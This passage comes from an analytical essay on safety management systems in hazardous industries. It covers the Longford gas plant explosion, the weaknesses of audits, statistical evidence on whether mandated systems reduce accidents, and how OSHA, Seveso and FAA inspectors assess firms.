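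The findings of the state government's royal commission, which the Coroner quotes at length, show how a system designed to catch hazards could miss one. Company procedures called for a hazard and operability study of every major existing plant. Esso completed the studies for Gas Plants 2 and 3. It budgeted for a study of Gas Plant 1 every year from 1995 to 1998 but never did it. A broader risk assessment in 1994 had avoided process hazards such as low temperature and loss of flow because the study was expected to cover them the following year. The next assessment was due in 1997, but Esso put all its sites on a five-year cycle, which moved it to 1999.

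Each of these decisions might have looked reasonable to the person who made it, but together they meant that nobody searched systematically for hazards in the oldest plant after 1994. The commission thought it "inconceivable" that the missing study would not have revealed factors behind the accident, because Esso's method prompted the team to consider "low temperatures" and "no flow".

Other elements of the system failed in similar ways. Esso's safety manual required staff to report every incident, however minor. Four weeks before the explosion, Gas Plant 1 lost its flow of hot oil and ice formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch, but nobody filed a report. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2003), in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, attributes this to how Esso measured safety. The company counted injuries that kept people off work and had cut them almost to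 zero, so staff reported events that might hurt an individual but overlooked those that might destroy the plant. Esso had also moved its plant engineers to Melbourne in 1992 without assessing the risk, although its system covered management of change.

The commission concluded that reliance on OIMS to keep Gas Plant 1 safe had been "misplaced". Clarke's summary includes the criticism that the system had become an end in itself and that people at Esso assumed a better OIMS meant a safer plant.

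One accident can't show how often firms with admired systems fail, and even a good signal will sometimes precede a disaster. Longford is also an awkward example for an argument about mandates, because OIMS was a corporate system and the state's safety law relied heavily on self-regulation. But this arguably makes the case more damaging, because a voluntary system with a strong reputation ought to be better evidence about a firm than a compulsory one, and the industry still drew the wrong conclusion from OIMS.

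Esso's records were fairly honest. Its budgets included a hazard study for four years although the study had not been done, and anyone who asked to see it would have found this out. The case is therefore strong evidence against trusting a firm because it has a system, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a careful reader can learn something from the records.

### What safety audits detect

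A major Exxon audit before the explosion gave Esso what Hopkins calls "a clean bill of health". The auditors examined the incident reporting system without noticing that staff did not use it for serious process upsets, and they overlooked the missing hazard study. The Lloyd's Market Association says the inquiries after the accident criticized Esso's auditing as plentiful but poor in quality.

Repeated audits are weaker evidence of competence than they seem if they are not independent. With the invented pass rates above, passing two fully independent inspections would raise the probability that a firm is competent to 84 per cent. If the second inspector reads the same files and asks the same questions as the first, the same weak firms will pass both, and the probability will stay at 69 per cent.

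In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) examine whether auditors test how well risk controls function in hazardous daily work or mostly focus on paperwork. They conclude that audits "provide comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems". Hutchinson, who was a working safety manager as well as a doctoral student, told the podcast The Safety of Work that audits are "very socio-political", with many conflicting interests. The podcast also discussed his research on "fantasy documents", safety plans that promise more than they deliver. An auditor who checks such a plan against a list of required contents will find it complete.

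Another paper by Hutchinson uses accident investigations to examine how audits fail. Investigations can reveal how audits go wrong, but, like the European figure of 85 per cent, they leave out the plants that had no accident.

Thomas describes a more direct test, in which Hurst and colleagues (1996) used a standardized audit tool to assess safety management at major-hazard sites in Europe. The results predicted neither lost-time injuries nor leaks. Thomas cautions that serious failures may be too rare for a real relationship to show. That is a good reason for care about explosions, but probably a weaker one for injuries and leaks, which are much more common.

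Hopkins's rule of thumb is that an audit that reports only good news is a bad audit. The Victorian Coroner similarly recommended that Esso have its auditors look for errors and that the company treat each discovery as an achievement. An outsider could apply this to a firm's audit reports by looking for serious faults and evidence that the firm fixed them. The number of findings would be a poor guide, because an auditor can always fill a report with missing signatures and out-of-date forms.

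### The reply from supporters of mandates

Supporters can accept most of this and still defend the law, because a mandate might make firms safer while making them harder to tell apart. *Culture follows structure*, from HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, credits aviation, nuclear power and rail with "transformative reductions in harm" after they built safety management into their organizations and made it a regulatory requirement. But much else changed in those industries over the same years. Large American airlines were not required to have an SMS until 2015, so the mandate cannot explain any progress they made before then.

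If a mandate does improve firms, an outsider can be more confident that a given firm is competent, but the firm's documents add little to that confidence. Suppose the mandate raises the share of competent firms from 50 to 70 per cent, with the documents as widespread as before. A firm that has them is then 71 per cent likely to be competent, only one percentage point above the industry as a whole. A neighbour of the plant would have good reason to worry less, but an insurer choosing between two plants would be no better off. This part of the reply therefore requires evidence that mandates reduce accidents.

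Hopkins uses Longford to argue for compulsion. Operators of the offshore fields that supplied the plant and the pipelines that carried its gas away already had to make a safety case to a regulator. Hopkins argues that the same rules at Longford would almost certainly have made Esso do the study of Gas Plant 1, which it had put off to save money. The royal commission also wanted Esso to have detailed external obligations, with someone monitoring whether it met them. Victoria introduced safety cases for major hazard facilities in 2000, and ExxonMobil's *Longford safety case summary* still names OIMS as the site's safety management system.

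This account of how a mandate could have helped is persuasive, though Hopkins acknowledges that reasoning about what would otherwise have happened is speculative. It assumes the regulator would have noticed that one of the three plants had no study, which Exxon's auditors missed. It also relies on the regulator's scrutiny, so it gives an outsider no reason to trust a system that nobody has examined closely.

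Supporters also reply that systems differ in quality and that an expert can see the difference. Thomas's overall conclusion gives them some support. The review found that well-implemented systems, especially those the organization puts effort into, are associated with better safety performance, and it suggested that effort across the whole system may matter more than any particular element. Hurst and Ratcliffe, in *Development and Application of a Structured Audit Technique*, describe a method from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for assessing the quality of safety management at major-hazard plants.

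A grade of this kind is good evidence only if it predicts accidents, and the disappointing 1996 results show that this is hard to achieve. Weak firms must also keep doing badly once they know what the assessors look for. If coaching raised their pass rate in the invented example from 40 to 80 per cent, a pass would mean only a 53 per cent probability of competence, barely better than the documents alone. The assessor also has to share the grade, because a neighbour who knows only that the plant has the system the law requires can still put the probability of competence at only 51 per cent.

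## Whether mandated systems reduce major accidents

The defence of mandates depends on whether they make an industry safer. OSHA predicted a very large improvement from its rule, but researchers who looked for a decline in accidents in American and European records found none. This is good evidence against a large effect, but major accidents are so rare that a modest, still useful effect could go undetected.

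### OSHA's forecast and the early records

OSHA had to justify the cost of PSM when it issued the standard in 1992. It forecast, as quoted by Rosenthal and colleagues, that in the sixth to tenth years the standard would reduce the risk by 80 per cent and prevent 264 deaths and 1,534 injuries and illnesses a year. If 264 deaths were 80 per cent of the total, OSHA must have expected about 330 a year without the standard, equivalent to fourteen explosions like the one at Pasadena. Organization Resources Counselors, whose positions industry generally accepts, agreed with the forecast. The Environmental Protection Agency expected its parallel scheme of 1996 to bring a further, smaller reduction.

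Michael Elliott, who wrote the 2006 review with Rosenthal and Kleindorfer, had earlier examined the accidents that American facilities reported to the Environmental Protection Agency for 1995 to 1999. He found no statistically significant trend in accidents or injuries. The data begin three years after OSHA issued the standard, so they contain no baseline, and they end near the start of the period to which the 80 per cent applied. But the last of the initial hazard analyses were due in May 1997, and if that work was going to remove most of the risk, accidents should have fallen noticeably by 1999.

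Two analysts studied the database of major accidents that governments report to the European Commission. Pitblado concluded in 2004 that the accident rate had not fallen significantly over the previous ten to twenty years, and that average severity on a seven-point scale had not changed. Michalis updated the figures and found the total number of accidents "relatively constant". These results are weaker evidence about safety management systems than they look, because the EU did not require such systems until the Seveso II Directive of 1996, and much of the flat record comes from years when the earlier rules on engineering applied.

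The law had not produced the results OSHA forecast. The theory may have been wrong, or firms may have failed to build effective systems, as Rosenthal and colleagues believed.

### The European count for 2019 to 2022

The European Commission's *Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) is more positive. The Commission reports that the EU averaged fewer than 30 major accidents a year between 2005 and 2022, and that the average fell to 22 a year in 2019 to 2022. It treats its accident data as evidence that the Seveso III Directive "significantly contributes" to keeping major accidents infrequent.

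The figure of 22 appears to be a mistake. The Commission's database held 87 published events for those four years, or 21.75 a year, but only 62 were major accidents, an average of 15.5 a year. The rest were 24 near misses and one "other" event.

The count is incomplete, so the lower number does not strengthen the Commission's case. The database showed 16 major accidents in 2019, 16 in 2020, 24 in 2021 and 6 in 2022. It omits accidents still under investigation, and the Commission notes in a footnote that reports tend to arrive six months to two years after the event. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop from 24 to 6, so late reporting is the most likely explanation. Without 2022, the average rises to 18.7 a year.

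The comparison with earlier years is also doubtful. The Commission does not make clear whether "fewer than 30" refers to major accidents or to all entries. If it refers to all entries, both figures count the same thing, but governments have some discretion over which near misses they report. The earlier years presumably also include the United Kingdom, which had about 8 per cent of the EU's covered sites in 2018 and has since left the EU. The death toll is uncertain too, because the Commission's text gives 40 deaths for the four years, while the annual figures in its chart add up to 24.

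Even a perfect count of accidents would not isolate the effect of compulsory systems. The duty to have one was already in force in 2005, so all the data from 2005 to 2022 come after the change, and the Commission has no similar plants without the duty for comparison. Accidents could have fallen because sensors improved, old plants closed or hazardous production moved to other continents.

The count also gives a rough accident rate. With 11,059 covered sites in 2022, 15.5 major accidents a year is about 1.4 per thousand sites.

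### How many accidents a test needs

Random variation alone makes accident counts rise and fall from year to year, and a test has to distinguish the effect of a rule from that variation. Suppose a researcher counts accidents for equal periods before and after a rule that cuts the rate by a share *r*. The researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of getting a statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. If accidents occur independently of one another, the expected number of accidents in the earlier period, *μ*, has to be about:

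*μ = 7.85 × (1 + 1/(1 − r)) / (ln(1 − r))²*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 7.85 follows from the choice of 80 per cent and 5 per cent. The smaller the reduction, the closer the denominator is to zero and the more accidents the test needs. At the European rate of 15.5 a year, the formula gives these results:

| True reduction in accidents | Accidents needed before the rule | Years needed before and again after |
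|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 49 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 355 | 23 |
| 10% | 1,493 | 96 |

An effect as large as OSHA forecast would be easy to detect in a population the size of Europe's. If major accidents had fallen by 80 per cent after 1996, Pitblado and Michalis would very probably have noticed, even with only a few years of data. A 20 per cent reduction would spare Europe about three major accidents a year, but a researcher would need 46 years of consistent records to detect it reliably. The industry would change so much over that time that nobody could attribute the reduction to the rule.

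Detecting a 20 per cent reduction in major accidents takes about 253,000 site-years of records before the rule and as many again afterwards. A company with 50 sites would need about 5,000 years to collect each set of records. Outsiders can therefore safely ignore a company's claim that its own record of major accidents proves that its SMS works.

These figures are also optimistic, because they depend on the definition of a major accident staying the same and on firms reporting as fully after the rule as before it. But an SMS is supposed to make people report more, so an industry that adopts one might record more incidents while becoming safer. A naive comparison would make the better reporting look like a failure.

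### Aviation and rail

When the FAA extended its SMS rule in 2024, several commenters asked for proof that such systems reduce accidents. The FAA replied that it "acknowledges the lack of studies documenting reduced accident rates under SMS". It estimated that the rule would cost $47.4 million a year, not counting the cost of fixing any hazards that firms find, and assessed the benefits only qualitatively.

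The FAA offered two substitutes for a study. The first was what it called anecdotal evidence from firms that had adopted an SMS voluntarily. One firm told the agency that its executives now heard about new safety issues sooner, and that formal action on high-risk issues followed within hours. Another had seen a substantial drop in the main risks it tracked. These improvements are plausible, but firms keen enough to volunteer are also the most likely to see improvements and report them.

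The other substitute was a review of past accidents. Between 2015 and 2019, charter and commuter operators had 215 accidents that killed a total of 121 people. FAA analysts picked out 35 of these that an SMS could have mitigated, then added 4 air tour accidents and 11 that involved aircraft design or production. The analysts already knew how each accident had happened, which makes it easy to imagine that an SMS would have caught the cause. The FAA conceded that the probability of mitigation was uncertain.

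One of the FAA's later examples shows the weakness of its method. The agency listed ten more accidents from 2020 and 2021 that an SMS could potentially have prevented, including a helicopter crash at Calabasas, California, that killed nine people. But the operator already had an SMS, and American accident investigators named the lack of use and oversight of that system as a contributing factor.

The FAA's figures can also be used to estimate how long statistical proof may take. If an SMS prevented all 35 charter accidents, the total would fall by 16 per cent. At 43 accidents a year, a before-and-after comparison would need nearly 13 years of data on each side to detect that drop. If an SMS prevented half of the 35, the comparison would need about 53 years on each side. The analysts looked mainly at accidents with deaths or serious injuries, so the true effect could be larger and show up sooner.

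Canada began requiring its airlines to have an SMS in 2005, ten years before the United States did, so its record is longer. According to Canadian House of Commons figures cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, commercial aviation accidents fell from 128 in 2006 to 62 in 2016. Accidents to all Canadian-registered aircraft, excluding ultralights and some other types, fell from 258 to 193. Subtracting the commercial accidents leaves 130 non-commercial accidents in 2006 and 131 in 2016. Commercial accidents halved while the rest stayed level, which looks roughly like what a successful mandate on commercial operators would produce.

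The mandate did not cover most commercial operators. It applied to airlines but left out air taxis, which accounted for about 60 per cent of the deaths in commercial accidents over the period. *Recommendation A16-12*, issued by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the country's independent accident investigator, reports that operators under the mandate flew about 95 per cent of passenger miles, but about 90 per cent of all aviation certificate holders were not required to have an SMS. To learn anything about the mandate from the fall, a researcher would have to separate the figures for airlines from those for other commercial operators. If air taxis improved as much as airlines did, something other than the mandate was probably responsible.

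Transport Canada's internal *Audit of the Oversight Practices of Safety and Security Management System* (2017) found that nobody could yet draw a direct link between SMS rules and accident rates, though accident rates were falling while traffic grew. The auditors attributed this difficulty partly to the federal transport regulator's own programmes, which had vague and inconsistent objectives for the rules and collected performance indicators that were not specific to them.

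The department then fully evaluated the aviation mandate between 2017 and 2019. Transport Canada's *Evaluation reports* lists the evaluation among the publications of 2021. According to Blacklock's Reporter's *Withheld Fed Audit For Years*, the department had no evidence that the mandate had improved airline safety, and kept the findings from the public for two years. Some interviewees worried that the department was "offloading regulations" onto operators.

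The delay is embarrassing for the department, but the finding is less damaging than it sounds, because a department that had not collected the right indicators was likely to find no evidence whether or not the mandate worked. The fair conclusion is that a wealthy country ran the policy for more than a decade without arranging to find out whether it succeeded.

Canada's railways have had the duty for longer, but the TSB (2024) says that after more than 20 years they have not demonstrated that their systems reduce risk to people, property or the environment. It also says that shipping companies with formal safety processes often fail to identify hazards or reduce risks. The TSB still wants the government to extend the aviation mandate to all commercial operators, and in March 2026 it rated the government's latest response only "satisfactory in part". It argues from its investigations that inspectors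 cannot watch every part of an operation all the time, so a firm must be able to find its own hazards. That is a reasonable ground for requiring an SMS, but it is not a measurement of the requirement's effects.

Thomas's 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) is the broadest attempt to collect such measurements. Thomas searched seven databases for peer-reviewed, English-language studies that measured the effect of a safety management system or its parts on safety. The search found 2,009 articles, of which 37 were relevant. Only 14 of the 37 concerned systems meant to prevent rare, severe accidents, and only four of those 14 used objective measures of safety. Five of the 37 were from aviation or shipping, and none were from rail.

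Most of the studies in Thomas's review had weak designs. Thomas graded them on a scale that Australia's medical research council uses for clinical evidence. Seventeen studies compared groups of organizations over the same period, and 16 were case series with no comparison group, the lowest grade on the scale. The only randomized trial did not measure safety outcomes.

Studies of severe hazards that used objective data had mixed results. British offshore installations with stronger management commitment and better health programmes had fewer accidents, but a European audit tool failed to predict leaks, as the previous section described. Thomas concludes that even the latest research could not adequately answer whether an SMS works. However, the summary at the front of the review includes a message to industry that such systems do "appear to reduce accidents and improve safety in high-risk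 industries". The positive results behind that claim come mainly from studies of everyday workplace injuries, so the claim is stronger than the evidence on major accidents supports.

A newer Australian study is unlikely to fill the gap because it does not set out to compare accident rates. The ATSB's *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* (AS-2025-005) was still under way in June 2026. The bureau began it because several recent investigations had found significant problems in how airlines and other operators use their systems. The study aims to document common deficiencies, which could help operators improve.

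### Voluntary certification and everyday injuries

Workplace injuries are common enough to give researchers the data they lack for explosions and crashes. Two large studies in 2024 examined OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for occupational health and safety management, now replaced by ISO 45001. To be certified, a workplace must set up the required procedures and pay an outside body to check them.

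Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined records from some of the largest certification bodies for 1995 to 2016 with official injury data on American workplaces. They found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. This selection effect would make certified workplaces look safer even if certification had no effect on safety.

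To separate the effect of certification from existing differences between workplaces, one study matched certified workplaces with others that had a similar estimated probability of certifying, and compared how injuries changed in each group. For example, if injuries fell from 10 to 7 a year in the certified group and from 10 to 9 in the other, the estimated effect of certification would be two fewer injuries a year. By this estimate, certification cut injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

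The method removes fixed differences between workplaces, but it cannot rule out the effects of other changes made at the same time as certification. A new plant manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and also replace the old machinery. American injury figures also depend on what employers record, and certification could lead them to record more injuries or fewer.

Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, found a less favourable result in Denmark. Using a national register of reportable accidents, they compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified systems between 2010 and 2018 with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. Two years before certification, the adopters already had a 14 per cent lower risk of severe accidents than the matched workplaces. Three years after, their risk was 15 per cent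 lower, so the difference had barely changed. The risk of all reportable accidents did not fall either.

Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that safer workplaces may choose to certify, or that workplaces may improve while they prepare for the certificate. The difference matters for a mandate because a law that forced everyone to prepare might reproduce an improvement from preparation, but it could not turn reluctant firms into the kind that volunteer. Following the same workplaces from five or six years before certification would help distinguish between these explanations. If the certified workplaces were already safer at that point, preparation is unlikely to have caused the gap.

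The American and Danish results conflict less than they seem to. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the Danish risk ratio runs from 0.76 to 0.98 before certification and from 0.75 to 0.97 afterwards. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent puts the change between a 17 per cent fall and an 18 per cent rise. The Danish data are therefore consistent with a modest benefit, though probably not with one as large as the American estimate. The two studies also count different things, since most injuries are not severe.

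Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that certified workplaces have fewer injuries on average, but how much of the difference certification causes remains uncertain. An insurer setting a premium for a firm that chose certification can use the average without knowing the cause, but a legislature considering a mandate needs to know the cause, because a mandate removes the choice that produces the selection effect. A mandate also covers firms unlike those in either study, which might gain less because they comply only on paper, or more because they have more room to improve.

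Applying these results to major accidents requires a further assumption, because the causes tend to differ. Most workplace injuries come from falls, lifting, tools and vehicles. A refinery explosion is more likely to start with a corroded pipe, a disabled alarm or a change that nobody reviewed. Handrails and gloves would reduce injuries without preventing any of those failures. Esso's excellent injury record before the Longford explosion shows that a company can have few injuries and still have a major accident.

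A 2008 study by Elliott, Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and others linked American data on everyday injuries with data on serious chemical accidents to test whether the two were related. Thomas reports that it found no real relationship, and regards it as perhaps one of the most relevant studies for high-risk transport. Because serious accidents are rare, however, a weak relationship can be as hard to detect as a modest improvement. Some parts of an SMS surely help with both kinds of harm. A firm that investigates incidents properly and controls its contractors should have fewer broken wrists and fewer fires. But a 20 per cent fall in injuries is not sound evidence of a 20 per cent fall in explosions.

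### Tests that could settle the question

A regulator could learn much more from a mandate by introducing it in stages and randomly choosing which firms go first. The FAA gave all existing charter and air tour operators the same deadline, May 2027. If it had required a randomly chosen half of the charter operators to comply three years before the rest, neither the enthusiasm of early adopters nor general progress in aviation could have explained a difference between the two halves.

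Even this trial would be too small if it counted only accidents. At 43 accidents a year, each half would be expected to have about 65 over the three years, enough to detect a fall of about 44 per cent but not one of 20 per cent. The FAA would have to measure something more frequent, such as unstable landing approaches. A chemical regulator could count small leaks or relief valve openings. Such measures should come from instruments where possible, since an SMS changes what staff choose to report. Researchers would also have to show that the events they count precede major accidents, because experience with injury data gives good reason to doubt it.

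Some existing laws allow comparisons that approximate a trial. The International Safety Management Code, which requires shipping companies to operate an SMS, took effect for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in 1998 and for most other cargo ships in 2002. Researchers could compare how casualties changed between those dates among ships under the code and ships not yet under it. They could also compare sites just above a threshold in the chemical rules, such as the limit for chlorine, with sites just below it, because the two groups should differ little. But some sites stay below a threshold on purpose, and there may be too few accidents near it to compare.

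Rosenthal and colleagues proposed a case-control study, which would compare facilities that had reported accidents with facilities that had not. This design makes better use of rare events than a before-and-after test. Suppose 30 per cent of ordinary sites are badly managed and bad management slightly more than doubles the risk of an accident. A study of the 62 European sites that had major accidents from 2019 to 2022, with four comparison sites for each, would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Those four years of data would be enough, whereas a before-and-after test needs 46 years to detect a 20 per cent improvement.

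Such a study would test whether the quality of a firm's system predicts its accidents, which an outsider needs to know when judging a particular firm. It would not measure the effect of the law, since every site in it would already be under the mandate.

It is hard to measure the quality of a safety management system fairly once managers and assessors know which sites had accidents. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore also wanted a prospective study, in which researchers survey the facilities first and then wait for accidents. Researchers could get results sooner by using assessments that inspectors wrote before the accidents, provided the inspectors judged how well each system worked and not just whether the firm had one.

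## What inspectors examine

OSHA, the European authorities and the FAA all want their inspectors to check whether a firm's staff follow its manuals and whether its equipment matches them. How much inspectors find out depends on which records, people and part of the site they pick.

### OSHA's question lists

OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.119, Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1994), an instruction to inspectors, set out a broad inspection in three stages. The inspector checked whether the employer had a program for each element of PSM, compared each program's quality with accepted industry practice, and then verified that staff carried the programs out. These inspections took so much time that OSHA did very few, according to its *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* (2017).

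In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 170. Two years later OSHA began an emphasis program for refineries, a series of planned inspections aimed at one kind of hazard. In its *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007), OSHA counted 36 fatal or catastrophic chemical releases at refineries since 1992, more than in the next three industries combined. OSHA tried a similar program at other chemical plants in 2009, took it nationwide in 2011, and merged the two in 2017. The National Law Review's *OSHA Updates Its Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals Instruction* reports that OSHA has since reaffirmed the merged program in a 103-page instruction.

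Before the programs began, OSHA had typically found extensive written documentation but inadequate implementation at refineries and large chemical plants. This finding bears directly on the value of a compulsory SMS, and it led OSHA to tell inspectors to check that employers did what their documents committed them to do. OSHA gives no figures for it, and most of the early inspections followed an accident, a complaint or a referral, so the sites were probably worse than average. Still, these were large companies with the money to do the work, and their documents had not reliably shown what they did in practice.

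To make inspections quicker, OSHA replaced the open-ended review with lists of questions that the inspector answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable". A "no" normally leads to a citation, a formal notice that the employer has broken a rule. The refinery program had one fixed list that OSHA published and one secret list that it planned to change every few weeks, giving inspectors each new version about seven days before it took effect. The 2017 program relies on secret, changing lists.

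Keeping questions secret partly prevents coaching, since a firm can't rehearse answers to questions it hasn't seen. But some questions are safe to publish. If a refinery knows the inspector will ask whether its pressure relief system can handle the current flow, the only good way to prepare is to check the system and enlarge it if necessary. By contrast, a firm can prepare for a question about whether a written plan exists just by writing one.

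OSHA expected the lists to allow more inspections, with potentially fewer violations found in each. *Lessons Learned from OSHA's Refinery and Pilot Chemical NEP's* (2013), a summary by the safety consultancy Primatech, reports that inspectors found more hazards with the lists than with the open-ended method. The comparison is rough because OSHA used the two methods in different years and chose the sites differently.

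### The steps of an inspection

A PSM inspection opens with a meeting at which managers explain the process, the worst possible releases and the controls meant to prevent them. Under the 2017 program, the inspector then asks for documents in two batches. The first batch covers the whole site: injury logs, a list of covered units with the quantity of each chemical, a summary of the PSM program, the emergency plan and the procedures for contractors.

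Next the inspector walks around the covered parts of the site, looking for differences between what the managers described and what is there. The inspector notes hazards such as corroded pipes, leaks and trailers parked close to a unit, and also asks workers and contractors where they think the program is weak.

The inspector then selects one or more process units to examine closely. The criteria include the chemicals involved, the age of the unit, past incidents, unresolved audit findings and workers' views. The inspector normally chooses a unit that earlier inspections under the program have not covered. OSHA warned in 2007 that these criteria were only a guide, because one recent refinery disaster had started in a unit that people thought was one of the safer ones.

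A good result applies only to the units the inspector selected. At Longford, an inspector who selected Gas Plant 2 would have asked for and received its hazard study, then moved on without learning that Gas Plant 1 had none.

Once the inspector has chosen a unit, the second batch of documents covers it in detail: piping diagrams, safe operating limits, the hazard analysis and what the employer did about its recommendations, incident reports, and the names and shifts of the operators. If the standard requires a document and the employer doesn't have it, the inspector can issue a citation for that alone.

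The refinery program also specified how to sample the records. The inspector read the training records of five workers picked at random, four hourly employees and one supervisor. The inspector also chose five relief devices, the valves that release excess pressure before a vessel bursts, and asked for the design calculations for each. The sample of pressure vessels favored higher-risk vessels. The inspector drew one at random from the three oldest in the unit, one from the three at the highest pressure, one from the three at the highest temperature, and so on, and read the complete history of each.

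A small sample is much more likely to reveal a widespread failure than an isolated one. Suppose a unit has 40 relief valves and 4 of them are too small. A random sample of five has a 43 per cent chance of including at least one undersized valve. If 10 are too small, the chance rises to 78 per cent. A clean sample is therefore fair evidence that a firm has no general problem with its relief valves, but weak evidence that every valve is sound.

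Inspectors use interviews to check the records. In its 1994 checklists, OSHA has inspectors ask operators and maintenance staff whether the hazard analysis addressed the hazards they know about, and ask members of the hazard analysis team whether they had complete information on the process before they started. Inspectors also compare equipment with its documentation, such as by checking that relief valves are the right size for the highest pressure expected. If they find many deficiencies, they may extend the inspection to other units.

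### What OSHA cites

*OSHA Process Safety Management Enforcement*, a set of slides by Wanko, the head of OSHA's chemical process safety office, breaks down the citations from 559 inspections between January 2017 and January 2020.

| PSM element | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical integrity | 235 | 24% |
| Process safety information | 214 | 22% |
| Operating procedures | 167 | 17% |
| Process hazard analysis | 131 | 13% |
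| Contractors | 52 | 5% |
| Management of change | 49 | 5% |
| Compliance audits | 40 | 4% |
| Emergency planning and response | 32 | 3% |
| Training | 30 | 3% |
| Employee participation | 13 | 1% |
| Incident investigation | 13 | 1% |
| Pre-startup safety review | 12 | 1% |

The shares are approximate because the rows add up to 988, while Wanko gives the total as 761. The ranking is more reliable because other counts agree with it. Inspectioneering's *A Quick Review of Recent OSHA PSM Citations* (2019) put mechanical integrity first and process safety information second in 2016 and 2017. In the first year of the refinery program, nearly 80 per cent of citations concerned the top four elements in the table or management of change, according to OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* (2009). More than half of the citations came from 18 specific requirements.

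Mechanical integrity and process safety information lead partly because inspectors can check a firm's claims against independent evidence. For example, they can check whether a piping diagram shows the relief valve on a compressor. Wanko lists a hose past its use-by date, a gas detector that did not detect ammonia, and machinery rooms without self-closing doors at ammonia refrigeration plants. Inspectors can also check compliance with engineering codes, since PSM lets the employer choose a code and then requires the employer to follow it. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) gives the example of a piping code that calls for thickness measurements at least every five years on the most dangerous lines, so an inspector can find a violation from two dates alone. These elements also offer more chances to fail, since a site may have hundreds of valves but only one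 employee participation plan.

Even so, many mechanical integrity citations concern documents. Of the 235 citations, 83 were for failing to establish and implement written maintenance procedures. Another 43 were for not carrying out inspections and tests, and 35 were for leaving known deficiencies uncorrected.

Hazard analysis is harder to judge. At refineries, a leading cause of citations was that the employer had no system for resolving the hazard team's recommendations, many of which were more than five years old. An inspector can establish that by checking the recommendations and their dates. But inspectors also found hazards that the teams had overlooked, such as a bypass valve that an operator could reach only by crawling across a pipe rack. To find that, an inspector had to look at the valve and consider how it would be used in an emergency, which amounts to redoing a small part of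 the hazard analysis.

The low numbers at the bottom of the table are poor evidence that firms do those things well. For employee participation, the 1994 checklist lists no physical conditions to observe, so the inspector depends on a written plan and on what workers are willing to say. For incident investigation, an unreported incident leaves the inspector no investigation to fault. A review of Esso's investigation files before the Longford explosion would have missed the best warning available, the earlier loss of hot oil, because nobody reported it.

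Citations also depend on what the inspector asks. In the first three years of enforcement, operating procedures, mechanical integrity and training together made up nearly half of all citations. Training's share has since fallen to about 3 per cent. Firms may have improved their training, or inspectors' newer question lists may contain more questions about equipment. In 1995 many employers had not yet reached the deadline for their hazard analyses, which would also have kept early citations for that element low.

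Citation totals are a bad way to rank companies or years. The first 14 refineries averaged 25 PSM citations each, while later inspections of all kinds of plants averaged fewer than two. Refineries have far more equipment, and OSHA had told its inspectors to consider citing every applicable violation there. Inspectioneering counted 1,009 citations in 2016 and 653 in 2017, a fall of 35 per cent that probably has more to do with the number and type of inspections than with any sudden improvement in the plants.

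The pass rate is more useful to an outsider. Wanko reports that OSHA found 34 per cent of the sites in compliance and that 8 per cent of the visits led to no inspection, so a little over a third of the inspections that went ahead ended in a pass. A pass can be informative because most inspected sites didn't get one, but nobody has shown that the sites that passed later had fewer accidents.

### Seveso inspections

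European guidance gives the inspector more open questions. Papadakis and Porter (1999) wrote *Guidance on Inspections as Required by Article 18* for the Seveso II Directive, but its seven headings are the seven issues in Annex III of Seveso III. The inspector first checks that the operator has written a major-accident prevention policy, then that a management system carries it out, and then that the system delivers the right measures and hardware in practice. The inspector uses interviews, documents and direct observation.

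| Annex III issue | What the inspector tries to establish |
|---|---|
| Organisation and personnel | Who is responsible for carrying out the policy, and do staff understand its objectives? |
| Identification and evaluation of major hazards | Has the operator found all the major hazards, and is there a clear link from each one to the measures against it? |
| Operational control | Are there procedures for maintenance, periodic inspection and permits to work? |
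| Management of change | Are there procedures for modifications, and checks before an installation starts up? |
| Planning for emergencies | Has the operator tested its plans, and revised them where necessary? |
| Monitoring performance | Are the operator's measurements relevant and complete, and does it investigate near misses? |
| Audit and review | What did the audits recommend, and what did the operator do about it? |

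One suggested question about the prevention policy is "Is it only a policy?" The inspector is supposed to find out whether managers have turned the policy into clear objectives that the relevant staff know, and whether they discuss it regularly at management meetings.

An American inspector's "no" refers to a particular requirement, so two inspectors should often agree on it. A European inspector has more room to judge whether the parts of a system work together. That judgment is closer to what an outsider wants to know, but it depends more on the inspector. Papadakis and Porter recognize this and expect each authority to develop its own criteria, checklists and other tools. An operator could therefore get different verdicts on the same system in different countries.

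### Design and performance in aviation

FAA inspectors use separate sets of questions to assess the design and performance of an airline's systems. In a design assessment, they check whether the airline's written procedures meet the regulations, who is responsible for each process, who has the authority to change it, what controls it contains and how the airline measures its results. In a performance assessment, they check whether staff follow those procedures and whether the procedures produce the intended result.

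An airline can have adequate written procedures and still fail an inspection of how it works in practice. It can also pass that inspection for a while with a poor procedure if experienced staff make up for it, but the weakness will show when those people leave.

Many aviation authorities also grade each part of an SMS on a four-step scale. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group, a body of regulators that includes the FAA, set it out in an evaluation tool. The steps are easiest to see in a hazard reporting system:

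- Present: the firm's manual describes a way to report hazards.
- Suitable: the arrangement fits the size of the firm and the risks of its work. A reporting form that mechanics can open only on an office computer may not suit a night maintenance crew.
- Operating: staff send in reports, and someone assesses them.
- Effective: the firm removes or controls the hazards that staff report.

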